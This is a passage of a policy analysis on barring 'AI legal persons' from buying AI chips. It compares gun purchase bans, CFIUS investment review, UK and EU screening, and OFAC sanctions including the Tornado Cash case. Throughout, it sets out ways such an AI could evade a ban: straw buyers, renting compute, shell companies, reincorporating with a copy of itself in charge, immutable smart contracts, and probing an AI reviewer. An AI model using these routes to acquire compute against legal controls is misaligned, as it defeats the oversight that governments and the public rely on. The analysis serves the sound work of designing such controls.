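These bans also depend on records of who is barred. Webster and Wintemute describe a 2013 study by Swanson and colleagues that followed more than 23,000 people hospitalised in Connecticut for serious mental illness. After the state began sending disqualifying mental-health records to the FBI, having such a record was associated with 31% lower odds of violent crime. Studies of gun bans for people under domestic-violence restraining orders found 8% to 19% fewer killings of intimate partners. In one of these studies, the reduction appeared only in states with good enough records. A ban on AI buyers would start without any records of this kind.

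### State laws on checks and permits

Refusing a gun sale might help in individual cases without changing a state's crime rate. In a 2000 paper, Ludwig and Cook compared 32 states where the Brady Act introduced new checks with states that already had similar laws, and found no detectable effect on homicide overall.

In 1991, California extended background checks to private gun sales and barred people convicted of violent misdemeanors from buying guns. Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues (2019) estimated what would have happened without these changes using a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that had tracked California's death rates before 1991. They found no net effect on gun homicides over the next ten years. Gun suicides fell relative to the synthetic control, but so did other suicides, which the changes should not have affected.

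This does not contradict the study of individuals. If 1.29 is the right ratio, a denial cut gun and violent arrests by about 22%, but a reduction of that size among roughly a thousand young applicants would be too small to detect in a state of 30 million people. Poor compliance may also explain the result. When Colorado, Delaware and Washington extended checks to private sales in the 2010s, the number of checks clearly rose only in Delaware, which suggests that many private sellers in the other two states ignored the law.

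Permit laws have done better in these studies. Since 1995, Connecticut has required handgun buyers to get a permit by giving fingerprints, taking a safety course and applying to the police. Rudolph and colleagues (2015) estimated that the law reduced gun homicides by 40% over its first ten years. However, they compared Connecticut with a weighted average of other states that was mostly Rhode Island, so an unusual run of killings in that one small state could distort the result. McCourt and colleagues (2020) re-analysed the law's effect with data up to 2017 and estimated a 28% reduction. They also found that gun homicides rose by 47% after Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007. They found no consistent benefit from background checks without permits in Maryland and Pennsylvania.

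The permit results are encouraging but rest on very few states. Synthetic controls cannot rule out that something else that happened in Connecticut in 1995 or in Missouri in 2007 explains the results. RAND, a research institute, graded the whole literature in the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*. It found moderate evidence that dealer background checks reduce gun homicides, but inconclusive evidence on the effect of extending checks to private sales.

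If permits do work better, it may be because the applicant deals with the police instead of a shop that wants to make a sale. Private sellers can also simply ask to see the permit. A permit for large compute orders could work the same way, with a regulator looking into who directs the buyer.

### Stand-ins, scale and punishment

Researchers can measure the histories of the groups barred from having guns. *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime*, a study of Californians who legally bought handguns in 2001, found that eight types of earlier offence predicted later violence. Nobody has comparable data on AI legal persons, so the case for barring them has to rest on theory.

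These studies are more informative about evasion, but a buyer needs far more AI chips than guns. A robber needs only one pistol, while a training run like DeepSeek-V3's takes about 2,000 chips, and a stand-in who ordered that many would attract attention. An AI legal person could recruit 200 people to buy about ten chips each, but any of them might talk to the police, and it would still have to bring the chips together in one place with enough power and cooling. Straw purchases are therefore a less promising way to get the hardware for a large training run than to get a gun. They would work much better for acquiring enough hardware to run a few extra copies of the AI.

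The human stand-ins could go to prison, as they can now. But Section 932 applies only if they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, that the real buyer is barred. If an AI system posed as an ordinary employer and asked its staff to order equipment, the staff might be innocent, and prosecutors would then have nobody to charge except the AI.

A court cannot imprison an AI legal person, but it can take its property. Section 934 allows a fine of up to twice the gross proceeds of a straw purchase or trafficking offence. This suits a trafficker who sells guns for profit, but an AI system that wanted chips for its own use might have no proceeds, so the penalty would have to depend on its total assets.

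Suppose an AI legal person owns $10 million and stands to gain $1 million from a forbidden purchase of chips. If it would lose both when caught, the purchase would lose money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about 9%. If the chips would let it train a successor it values at $20 million, that chance would have to exceed about 67% to deter it. Forfeiture therefore deters small violations by rich AI systems fairly well, but works badly when the purchase is worth more than everything the system owns. It would deter even less if the system had already moved its money into shell companies.

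Straw-purchase law also barely addresses the easiest way around a ban on buying compute, which is to rent it. A company that buys chips with its own money, keeps them and rents them to an AI legal person can truthfully say it is the buyer, unlike Abramski. Only a rule against possession or use, like the one in subsection (g), would apply to the rental.

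## The record of case-by-case review of foreign acquisitions

In *case-by-case review*, officials examine each transaction and allow it, attach conditions or block it, whereas gun law bars buyers by status, whether or not a particular felon is dangerous. The best-known American example of such review is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which dates from 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and its members include the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Energy. It may consider only whether a foreign investment threatens national security.

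CFIUS has no authority over AI systems as such. Congress would have to create a similar power over purchases by AI legal persons, so the question here is whether case-by-case review would suit such purchases.

### Which deals the committee can review

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, closing a plant or ending a major contract, even if the holder never uses it. The power can come from shares, board seats, contracts or informal arrangements. A foreign fund with 7% of the votes therefore has control if it can terminate significant contracts, while an investor with 20% does not if it has made a binding promise to stay passive.

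In another of the regulation's examples, a general partner with 2% of a partnership controls it because the partner alone makes all the important decisions. This test, like the FCC's method of counting votes, would therefore cover an AI agent that runs a company without owning any of it.

A 2018 law let CFIUS review some non-controlling stakes in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The definition of critical technology relies mainly on the export control lists, and a separate table lists the infrastructure covered. A small stake counts if it brings access to confidential technical information, a seat on the board or a say in important decisions. CustomsMobile's *Transactions that are covered control transactions* gives the example of a 4% non-voting stake, which CFIUS can review because the investor can send an observer to board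 meetings. The law also covers purchases of land near ports and military sites.

Most filings are voluntary. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* sets out the main exceptions, which require a filing at least 30 days before the deal closes. One applies when an investor with substantial foreign government backing acquires 25% or more of the votes in a sensitive business. The other applies when sending the business's technology to the buyer would require an export licence.

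Skipping a voluntary filing is risky because, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out, CFIUS's power to call in a deal for review never expires. A deal that CFIUS has cleared is normally safe from a second review.

### From filing to decision

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs longer, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. It can then refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit a deal.

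In its annual report for 2025, CFIUS counts 347 filings.

| | 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Declarations** | 140, of which 51 were mandatory |
| **Cleared on the declaration alone** | 92 |
| **Full notices** | 207 |
| **Notices that led to an investigation** | 114 |
| **Notices withdrawn** | 61, of which the parties refiled 51 |
| **Notices cleared with a security agreement** | 15 |
| **Notices that ended in a presidential prohibition** | 2 |

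The deadlines can be restarted or paused. Cases that went to investigation took a median of 91 days, but the review period starts again if the parties withdraw a notice and refile it, which they often do when they need more time to negotiate conditions. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025. Government shutdowns also pause the deadlines, and the one in autumn 2025 lasted six weeks.

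Prohibitions are rare. Presidents issued nine decisions on the 2,263 notices from 2016 to 2025. But that number understates CFIUS's power, because most buyers facing prohibition give up before the deal reaches the president. In 2025, parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS either found no conditions that would remove the risk or proposed conditions that the parties would not accept.

Deals that the parties don't report to CFIUS are a bigger problem. CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases in 2025 from tips, news reports, intelligence and commercial databases. It looked into 90 of them, opened 62 formal inquiries and requested nine filings. An order for chips may not leave the public trace that a company takeover usually does.

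### Agreements that let a deal go ahead

A mitigation agreement allows a deal to proceed on conditions meant to remove the security risk. It might bar the foreign owner from certain computer networks or require a government-approved security director. Federal agencies then monitor the company through reports, audits and inspections, often with help from an outside monitor. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 sets of agreements and conditions.

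The agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* lists 79 for the year before.

CFIUS lists nine fines since 2018 on its enforcement page, totalling about $91 million, with none for 2025. The largest was a $60 million fine against T-Mobile in 2024. The company had agreed to protect sensitive data as a condition of its merger with Sprint, but between August 2020 and June 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access and was slow to report some incidents. CFIUS fined another company $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left nobody to do the security director's job.

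An agreement like this could let an AI legal person own a data centre while an approved human operator controlled what ran there. But a breach would have to be discovered much sooner than T-Mobile's was. A training run like DeepSeek-V3's takes about two months, and a fine three years later would not undo it. The operator would need to see the work as it happened and be able to stop it, and the AI's owner would have to lack the power to replace the operator.

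### Three cases

Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon in March 2012 without first notifying CFIUS. The sites were near restricted airspace used by the Navy. CFIUS ordered construction to stop, and that September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the president had taken its property without due process of law.

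The court required the government to tell Ralls what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* describes the later order that made CFIUS hand over that evidence. Ropes & Gray (2014) put Ralls's losses at about $6 million. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

The Constitution guarantees due process to any "person", including companies, so an AI legal person would have a good chance of invoking it too. But the Ralls decision is narrow, as JD Supra's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling* argues. Ralls already owned the wind farms, while most buyers file before they close a deal and so have less property at stake. A government would therefore owe an AI less process for blocking a purchase beforehand than for ordering a sale afterwards. A statute that bars all AI legal persons would also avoid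 most individual hearings, because American courts don't require one for everyone a general law affects. The main remaining dispute would be whether a particular buyer is an AI.

The MineOne case comes closest to a ban on compute. The company, which was majority Chinese-owned, bought land in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in June 2022 and installed computers there to mine cryptocurrency. The site was within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. MineOne did not file with CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip. In May 2024 President Biden ordered the company to remove its equipment within 90 days and sell the land within 120.

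The president acted because of where the computers were and because some of the equipment was foreign and could have helped with spying. Nobody objected to the amount of computing power. The case shows that a government can force an owner to give up a computing site, but the order came 23 months after the purchase. Mining machines can't train AI models, but 2,000 AI chips at the same site could have completed about a dozen training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's in those 23 months.

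Two presidents made different decisions about Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel. Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to pay about $14.9 billion, including debt. CFIUS members could not agree on whether conditions would remove the risk to American steel production, and President Biden prohibited the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the purchase that June, after the companies signed a security agreement and promised to invest $11 billion by 2028.

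The agreement gave the government a *golden share*, which carries vetoes but no claim on profits. The president can block the company from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production abroad, cutting the promised investment or closing certain plants. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

A golden share suits decisions that a company makes rarely and can't easily hide, such as closing a steel plant, which takes months and puts people out of work. But an AI legal person could start training a successor on its own chips with one command, so a veto would be useful only if someone was monitoring those chips.

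The deal also shows how much case-by-case review depends on who decides. The buyer, the target and the statute were the same in January and June. By June the promised investment had grown and the terms were tougher, so the reversal may have been reasonable. But a rich AI legal person could also offer investment in return for approval, which officials could not grant under a ban without exceptions.

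### What the published cases leave out

These three cases are public because presidents must announce their decisions and companies can choose to talk. For almost all other cases, CFIUS will not confirm that a filing exists or disclose its outcome or the terms of any agreement. It broke with past practice when it named T-Mobile in 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg's *US Watchdog Cfius Discloses $60 Million Fine Against T-Mobile* (2024). The annual report mentions, without naming the company, a deal that a president prohibited in 2025 and CFIUS later settled by agreement. That description fits Nippon Steel.

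Even simple counts can be hard to reconcile. Wiley Rein reports five penalties for 2024, while CFIUS's enforcement page describes four.

Companies file voluntarily partly because they trust CFIUS not to reveal their plans. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how often CFIUS clears a deal that later does harm and how often it stops a harmless one, which are the two most important measures of the system. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the 15 agreements from 2025 are working. Most of the public cases are disputes, so they make review look more dramatic and more legally contested than it usually is.

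### Rules against standards

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow, provides a way to compare this system with a ban. Under Kaplow's definition, a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles what is forbidden before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, leaves that decision until afterwards. CFIUS applies a standard, since its members decide what threatens national security when they review each deal.

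Rules take more work to write than standards, because someone must work out the answers in advance. They are then easier to apply, because officials don't have to work out the answer in each case and people pay less for advice on what they may do. Rules are therefore better for frequent, similar conduct, and standards for conduct that is rare and varied.

Foreign takeovers are rare and varied, whereas purchases by AI legal persons might be frequent and similar to one another. If 10,000 AI legal persons each made one purchase a day that could involve a restricted asset, they would make 3.65 million such purchases a year, more than 10,000 times CFIUS's caseload in 2025.

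Suppose also that a rule costs $50 million a year to write and update, plus $1 for each purchase checked against it. A standard costs $5 million a year to maintain, plus $20,000 in officials' and lawyers' time for each review. These figures are invented, but the gap between them would have to be very wrong to change the result for daily purchases.

| Purchases a year | Cost of the rule | Cost of the standard |
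|---|---|---|
| **347 (CFIUS in 2025)** | $50 million | $12 million |
| **2,250** | $50 million | $50 million |
| **3,650** | $50 million | $78 million |
| **3.65 million** | $54 million | $73 billion |

If only one purchase in a thousand needed a review (the 3,650 row), the rule would still be cheaper, and regulators would need another rule to identify which purchases to review.

The best objection to this calculation is that AI could do the reviewing. If software could judge a purchase for less than about $13, the standard would become cheaper than the rule even at 3.65 million purchases a year. That seems quite possible, given how cheap AI work has become. But regulators would then rely on one AI system to judge whether another was dangerous. A buyer could also send millions of slightly different requests to find out which ones are approved, whereas a rule based on a chip's performance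 produces the same result every time.

Reviewing buyers instead of purchases would also cut the cost. CFIUS began a pilot in 2025 that collects information from investors before they have a deal. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports plans to vet frequent filers in advance. Reviewing each of the 10,000 AI legal persons once a year would cost about $205 million on the same assumptions, but a developer can retrain an AI system the day after it passes review.

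Kaplow also points out that a standard can turn into a rule over time, as decided cases show people what is allowed. This doesn't work well for CFIUS because its decisions are secret, so each new buyer's lawyers have to guess from rumours and their own past cases. A regulator of AI purchases could avoid this by publishing its reasons with confidential details removed.

The table does not include the harm caused by mistakes. A ban on foreign ownership of all sensitive businesses would have cost little to administer, but it would have stopped the 15 deals that CFIUS cleared with conditions in 2025 and many more that it cleared without any. Whether an equivalent ban on AI purchases would be too broad depends on how well lawmakers can draw up the list of barred assets. Chips of a given model, such as the H100, are alike, so they are easier to list than companies, which differ even within an industry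 such as steelmaking.

### Buyers who build instead of acquiring

CFIUS reviews acquisitions of businesses, so a foreign investor can often avoid review by building a new business instead, which lawyers call a *greenfield* investment. In the regulation's example, a foreign company arranges finance, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. CFIUS's main power does not apply because the company has not acquired an American business.

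Other examples that CustomsMobile reproduces make the gap wider:

- An empty warehouse is not a business, though a warehouse with its staff, equipment and customer list is.
- Land, machinery and stock bought from separate sellers for export are not a business.
- Proprietary software is not a business if the buyer gets nothing else with it.
- A long-term contract for a factory's entire yearly output of armoured personnel carriers is not an acquisition of the factory.

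Under such a law, an AI legal person could lease an empty warehouse, order 10,000 chips and hire technicians without an acquisition review. It could also sign a long-term contract for all the computing time a data centre can supply, the same kind of deal as the armoured-carrier contract.

The land rules cover part of this gap, as the MineOne case shows. *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Transactions by Foreign Persons Involving Real Estate* (Federal Register, 2020) sets them out separately from the rules on businesses. But they apply only to land close to a port or a sensitive government site, and a data centre can be almost anywhere with enough power. In February 2025 the Trump administration's investment policy called for stronger powers over greenfield projects, but a year later the regulation still contained its greenfield example.

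Leaving new construction out of review makes some sense for foreign investment, because a foreigner who builds a new steel plant adds to what the country has, and the existing plants stay American-owned. With compute, the danger comes from what the owner can do with the chips, whether the data centre is new or second-hand. A review system for AI legal persons would therefore have to cover chip orders and large contracts for computing time, or it would miss the most likely ways of getting compute.

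### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, relies more on fixed rules about who must file. Anyone buying into a company in a listed sector must get approval before their stake crosses 25%, 50% or 75%. The original 17 sectors include AI, computing hardware, energy and defence, and in July 2025 the government proposed adding water. A deal completed without the required approval is void, so the seller has as much reason as the buyer to check whether approval is needed.

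The British government received 1,143 notifications in the year to March 2025, more than three times as many as CFIUS received, and cleared the great majority within 30 working days. Officials learn of more deals when filing is compulsory, but they also have to review many harmless ones.

Two features of Britain's National Security and Investment Act would make it better suited than the American system to reviewing purchases by AI legal persons. It applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, so officials don't have to establish what kind of person the buyer is before they can review a deal. It also lets the government review purchases of assets alone, including land, equipment and ideas, and it treats gaining the right to use an asset as gaining control of it. In 2022 ministers used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to a Chinese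 company. On its wording, the act could also cover a large rental of chips. But buyers of assets don't have to notify the government, so it would first have to hear about the deal.

The European Union is moving toward compulsory screening as well. Its revised regulation became law in June 2026 but applies only from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then, the looser 2019 regulation applies. Every member state will have to screen a common list of sectors, including AI, energy, military equipment and digital infrastructure, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). The screening will also cover foreigners who invest through an EU subsidiary, though each country will still make its own decisions.

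Loyens & Loeff add that deals on the common list will need approval before they close. According to Arthur Cox's *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026), authorities will also have at least 15 months, and up to five years, afterwards to call in deals that nobody notified. CFIUS has no time limit for calling in such deals.

The new EU regulation still leaves a gap for greenfield projects. It defines them but lets each member state choose whether to review them, according to Mondaq's *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation*. An AI legal person that wanted to build a data centre could choose a member state that doesn't review such projects.

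### Reviewing only the largest purchases

Supporters of review can reply that officials don't need to see every purchase. The law could ban small purchases of listed chips and require a licence for large ones. If one in a hundred of the 10,000 AI legal persons applied each year, officials would have 100 cases, fewer than a third of CFIUS's caseload. A large data centre takes a long time to plan and build, so a 90-day review would be a fairly small burden on the buyer.

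If a purchase of ten chips is forbidden but one of ten thousand can be considered for a licence, a buyer would gain nothing by splitting a large order into small ones, because the small orders would be illegal. Under the usual arrangement, small purchases are unrestricted and large ones need approval, so buyers can avoid review by splitting their orders. Large sites are also easier to inspect, and a licence can require an independent human operator.

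The ban on small purchases would need an exception for the chips a system runs on, up to a combined total processing performance (TPP) of perhaps 200,000. A system that needed more would have to rent it, though one that needed over 12 million could apply for a licence.

The plan's weakness is that it would treat the most dangerous purchases most flexibly. The applicants would be the richest AI legal persons, which would have the most to offer in return for approval, and the Nippon Steel deal suggests that a president may be willing to bargain. Congress could limit the damage by capping the number of chips a licence can allow and letting no official waive the cap. The cap could allow enough chips to run a large business but too few to train a leading model quickly.

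## The record of economic sanctions that freeze property

Requiring a licence for large purchases does little to stop a buyer that never applies for one, unless someone reports the purchase. Economic sanctions address this by requiring everyone who might do business with the barred person to refuse. Their main tool in the United States is *blocking*, which freezes a person's property and forbids others to deal with that person.

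### How blocking works

The power to freeze property comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court opinion, explains that the president must first declare an emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then block any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides whom to block and keeps the list of names. Because the act applies to foreign threats, Congress would need to pass a domestic version to cover American AI legal persons.

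Blocking leaves the owner with title but takes away control and use. A bank that holds a blocked person's money must freeze it and report it. OFAC's definition of property also includes leases, contracts and services, so an American cloud company can't rent computing time to a blocked person, just as a shop can't sell them chips. Exceptions require a licence. A specific licence covers one applicant's transaction, and a general licence lets anyone carry out a certain kind of transaction without applying.

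Sanctions law is stricter with sellers than gun law because, according to JD Supra's *OFAC 50 Percent Rule*, a civil violation requires neither intent nor knowledge. In 2025 the maximum civil penalty was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. Criminal charges require a wilful violation.

These rules mainly bind Americans and people who use American banks or goods. *Secondary sanctions* threaten to cut foreigners off from the American financial system, or to freeze their property too, if they deal with a sanctioned party, even when the dealings have no American connection. In December 2023 President Biden threatened such sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Turkish exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. A compute ban would probably need a similar threat, since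 an AI legal person could have its chips delivered to a data centre abroad.

### The 50 percent rule

OFAC can't list every company that a blocked person owns. Its 50 percent rule automatically blocks any company in which blocked persons together own a stake of half or more, directly or indirectly. Until August 2014, OFAC did not add up the stakes of different blocked persons, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership*.

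In the table, X and Y are blocked persons, and A, B and C are companies.

| Who owns what | Blocked persons' share of the last company | Which companies does the rule block? |
|---|---|---|
| **X and Y each own 25% of A** | 50% | A |
| **X owns 50% of A, which owns 50% of B** | 25% | A and B |
| **X owns 25% each of A and B, which each own 50% of C** | 25% | None |
| **X owns 49% of A** | 49% | None |
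| **X owns 49% of C, and 49% of A, which owns the other 51% of C** | 74% | None |

The rule counts an indirect stake only if it runs through a company at least half owned by blocked persons. In the second row, A is blocked, so its half of B blocks B too. In the last row, A is not blocked, so its 51% of C doesn't count. X's total share of C is 49% plus 49% of 51%, or about 74%, but C can still trade freely. The FCC's method for broadcasters would count all 74% of the equity.

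Adding stakes together, as under the FCC's caps, would suit a ban on AI legal persons as a class. But a public company's total could change daily, and suppliers could become liable without any way of knowing that the total had passed the threshold.

The rule also applies to ownership but not control, so it would not cover an AI agent that manages a company it doesn't own. Other guidance from OFAC (2014) partly fills this gap by forbidding Americans to enter into a contract that a blocked individual signs, even on behalf of a company that isn't blocked. OFAC fined ExxonMobil $2 million over contracts signed by the blocked head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, but a federal court threw out the fine in 2019 because Exxon lacked fair notice of the rule. A similar rule could stop chip sellers from accepting an order signed by an AI agent, though the company the agent manages could get around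 it by having a human employee sign.

### Shell companies and sham transfers

For years, companies could fairly safely deal with a business if blocked persons owned less than 50% of it. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* describes three cases from 2025 in which staying below that threshold didn't help. In the largest, the San Francisco venture capital firm GVA Capital managed money for the blocked Russian oligarch Suleiman Kerimov through his nephew. The firm had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked, but OFAC fined it $216 million because its managers had dealt with Kerimov personally and knew the money was his.

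IPI Partners, a Chicago firm that invests in data centres, paid $11.5 million for accepting Kerimov's money. Kerimov, a blocked person, had held a financial interest in computing infrastructure for four years through intermediaries. IPI too had legal advice and written assurances that the investor was not acting for a sanctioned person.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) describes how owners give up property only on paper. One oligarch moved his jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. A company sanctioned for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new nominal owners, and kept operating. OFAC asks companies to watch for warning signs such as a sale at an unrealistic price, a transfer just before or after a listing, or a former owner who still makes the decisions. The law firm Davis Polk argues that the guidance weakens the clear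 distinction between ownership and control.

That seems right, and it shows how hard it is to keep a rule simple when rich people try to get around it. It would be harder with AI systems, because many of OFAC's warning signs concern relatives and old associates, and the nearest equivalents for an AI system are its developer, its owner and other copies of the same model. Like the drug company, a listed system could also reincorporate in the time it takes to register a company, and it could put a copy of itself in charge. A ban would have to cover AI legal persons as a class, because a list of names would always be out of date.

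Registering a company anonymously is easier than it should be. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed thousands of firms that set up companies, posing as customers who wanted secrecy. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for none at all. An AI system could send the same emails. The United States had planned to make most companies report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country.

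### The Commerce Department's version

The Commerce Department keeps its own list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It has usually treated a separately incorporated subsidiary as a different company, so a listed firm could set one up and keep ordering. In September 2025 it adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* notes that the rule followed OFAC's model but also required exporters to get a licence when they knew a customer had a listed owner and couldn't find out how large the stake was.

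This would usefully add to a ban on AI purchases, because buyers who hid their owners would lose purchases. But the rule was in force for only six weeks before the department suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade deal with China (Skadden, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). During the suspension, the restrictions again cover only listed companies and their branches (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025).

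The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the rule's suspension until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American entities by two months at the same time. Governments now bargain over the rule, and the six weeks it was in force are too short to show whether it worked. AI legal persons have no government of their own to bargain for them, but a country that hosted many of them might.

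### Tornado Cash

The Treasury has tried once to sanction software that runs by itself. The target was Tornado Cash, a mixer, which is a service that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace. Users pay a fixed amount, such as 100 ether (the currency of the Ethereum network), into a shared pool and get a secret key. They can later use the key to withdraw the same amount to a new address. With enough users in the pool, an observer can't tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

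The pools are *smart contracts*, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' ability to change or delete the pools, and nobody has been able to do either since.

On 8 August 2022 OFAC put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, mainly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The listing covered the website and 37 smart contracts, and OFAC revised it that November. Six users sued, some of whom had ordinary reasons for wanting privacy, such as donating to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. A federal district court ruled for the Treasury in August 2023, but the appeals court reversed the ruling in November 2024.

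Willett, writing for a three-judge panel, reasoned that the act allows the president to block property, and that property must be something a person can own. Ownership normally includes the right to exclude others, but nobody could exclude anyone from the pools, and even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

The Treasury replied that its definition of property includes contracts and services. The court answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and the pools had nobody on the other side. It considered the pools a tool for providing a service, not a service themselves. Unlike a vending machine, to which the district court had compared them, the pools have no owner who can shut them off.

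The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that OFAC could list. The Treasury chose not to appeal, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) recounts, and removed the listing on 21 March 2025.

### What the listing did to Tornado Cash

The sanctions greatly reduced use of the service, even though the software kept working. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) found that the service's transactions on Ethereum fell by about 72%. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that the service's activity on Ethereum and two other blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. Activity did not recover after the listing ended.

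Determined users kept depositing money in the mixer after the sanctions. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) reports that 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $63 million, in the first eight weeks. Brownworth and colleagues found that the money held in every pool except the largest eventually rose above its earlier level. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the Ethereum pools together lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months. These findings can both be true if the largest pool held most of the money, but the two studies also cover different periods.

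These figures may overstate how much mixing the sanctions prevented. Cristodaro and colleagues could not see whether users had moved to other services, and they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. Cryptocurrency prices had also crashed earlier in 2022.

Much of the effect came from companies between the users and the software. Wallet providers removed access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, and firms that pass transactions to the network refused to handle its transactions. Brownworth and colleagues found that large builders, the firms that assemble transactions into the blocks that make up the chain, began to exclude Tornado Cash transactions after the district court upheld the sanctions in 2023. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included them. Those blocks earned lower fees on average, so the two builders probably weren't including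 the transactions for profit.

Most companies obeyed once the law was clear, even though nobody could switch off the software, so a compute ban might also be widely obeyed. But a few willing builders were enough to keep the service running, and a single willing cloud company could likewise be enough to supply an AI legal person with compute.

### How an AI legal person differs

An AI legal person has bank accounts, contracts and possibly shareholders, so a government can freeze its property and punish those who deal with it. The Van Loon ruling would not protect it. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* makes a similar point about cryptocurrency organisations that keep some control over their software. Chips are also ordinary property, and somebody has to house and power them.

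An AI system could still shield its money from sanctions by creating an unchangeable smart contract that pays anyone who supplies the system with computing time. Under the court's reasoning, OFAC could not block the contract, although the government could still punish the supplier.

Lawmakers could prevent some of this by making control a condition of legal personhood. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires the smart contracts of certain online organisations to be "capable of upgrade or amendment". That requirement may make the contracts property that OFAC can block. Delaware's draft has a similar effect because it requires applicants to be able to terminate their AI agents. Neither condition would help with a system that never registered.

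### Effects on companies and trade

Blocking can seriously damage a company. In a 2017 working paper, the economists Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema compared companies sanctioned over Ukraine in 2014 with similar companies that were not. The sanctioned companies lost about a third of their revenue and more than half the value of their assets. Ahn and Ludema later found that companies important to the Russian state did better than other sanctioned companies, probably because the government protected them. An AI legal person without a powerful ally would have no such protection.

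Goods are harder to stop than companies, because they can travel through third countries. After 2022, Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply, especially of goods that sellers could no longer send to Russia. A 2023 study by Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov suggests that these extra exports replaced only a small part of the lost trade with Russia. But the Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia's imports of goods important for its weapons, which include many microchips, were only about 10% lower in 2023 than before the invasion. The microchips were mostly cheap, common ones, whereas few companies make the advanced chips used for AI.

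Middlemen can also help a sanctioned state reach its money. Reza Zarrab, a gold trader in Turkey, helped Iran access its oil and gas revenue in a Turkish state bank by converting it into gold and later by faking food sales. He pleaded guilty, testified against a banker, and was sentenced to time served (Russell 2026, *Key witness in Halkbank's Iranian sanctions evasion trial sentenced to time served*). Prosecutors relied heavily on him as an insider, and they might have no such witness if an AI system used other copies of itself as middlemen.

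### Companies that refuse lawful customers

Strict liability gives companies a reason to refuse anyone who might be barred. Suppose a chip seller would make $10,000 on an order but owe a $378,000 fine if the buyer was barred. If the authorities caught every violation, the seller would do better to refuse any customer with more than a 2.6% chance of being barred, including one who was 97% likely to be a lawful buyer. If the authorities caught only one violation in ten, the cut-off would still be about 26%. Real fines for honest mistakes are usually well below the maximum, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

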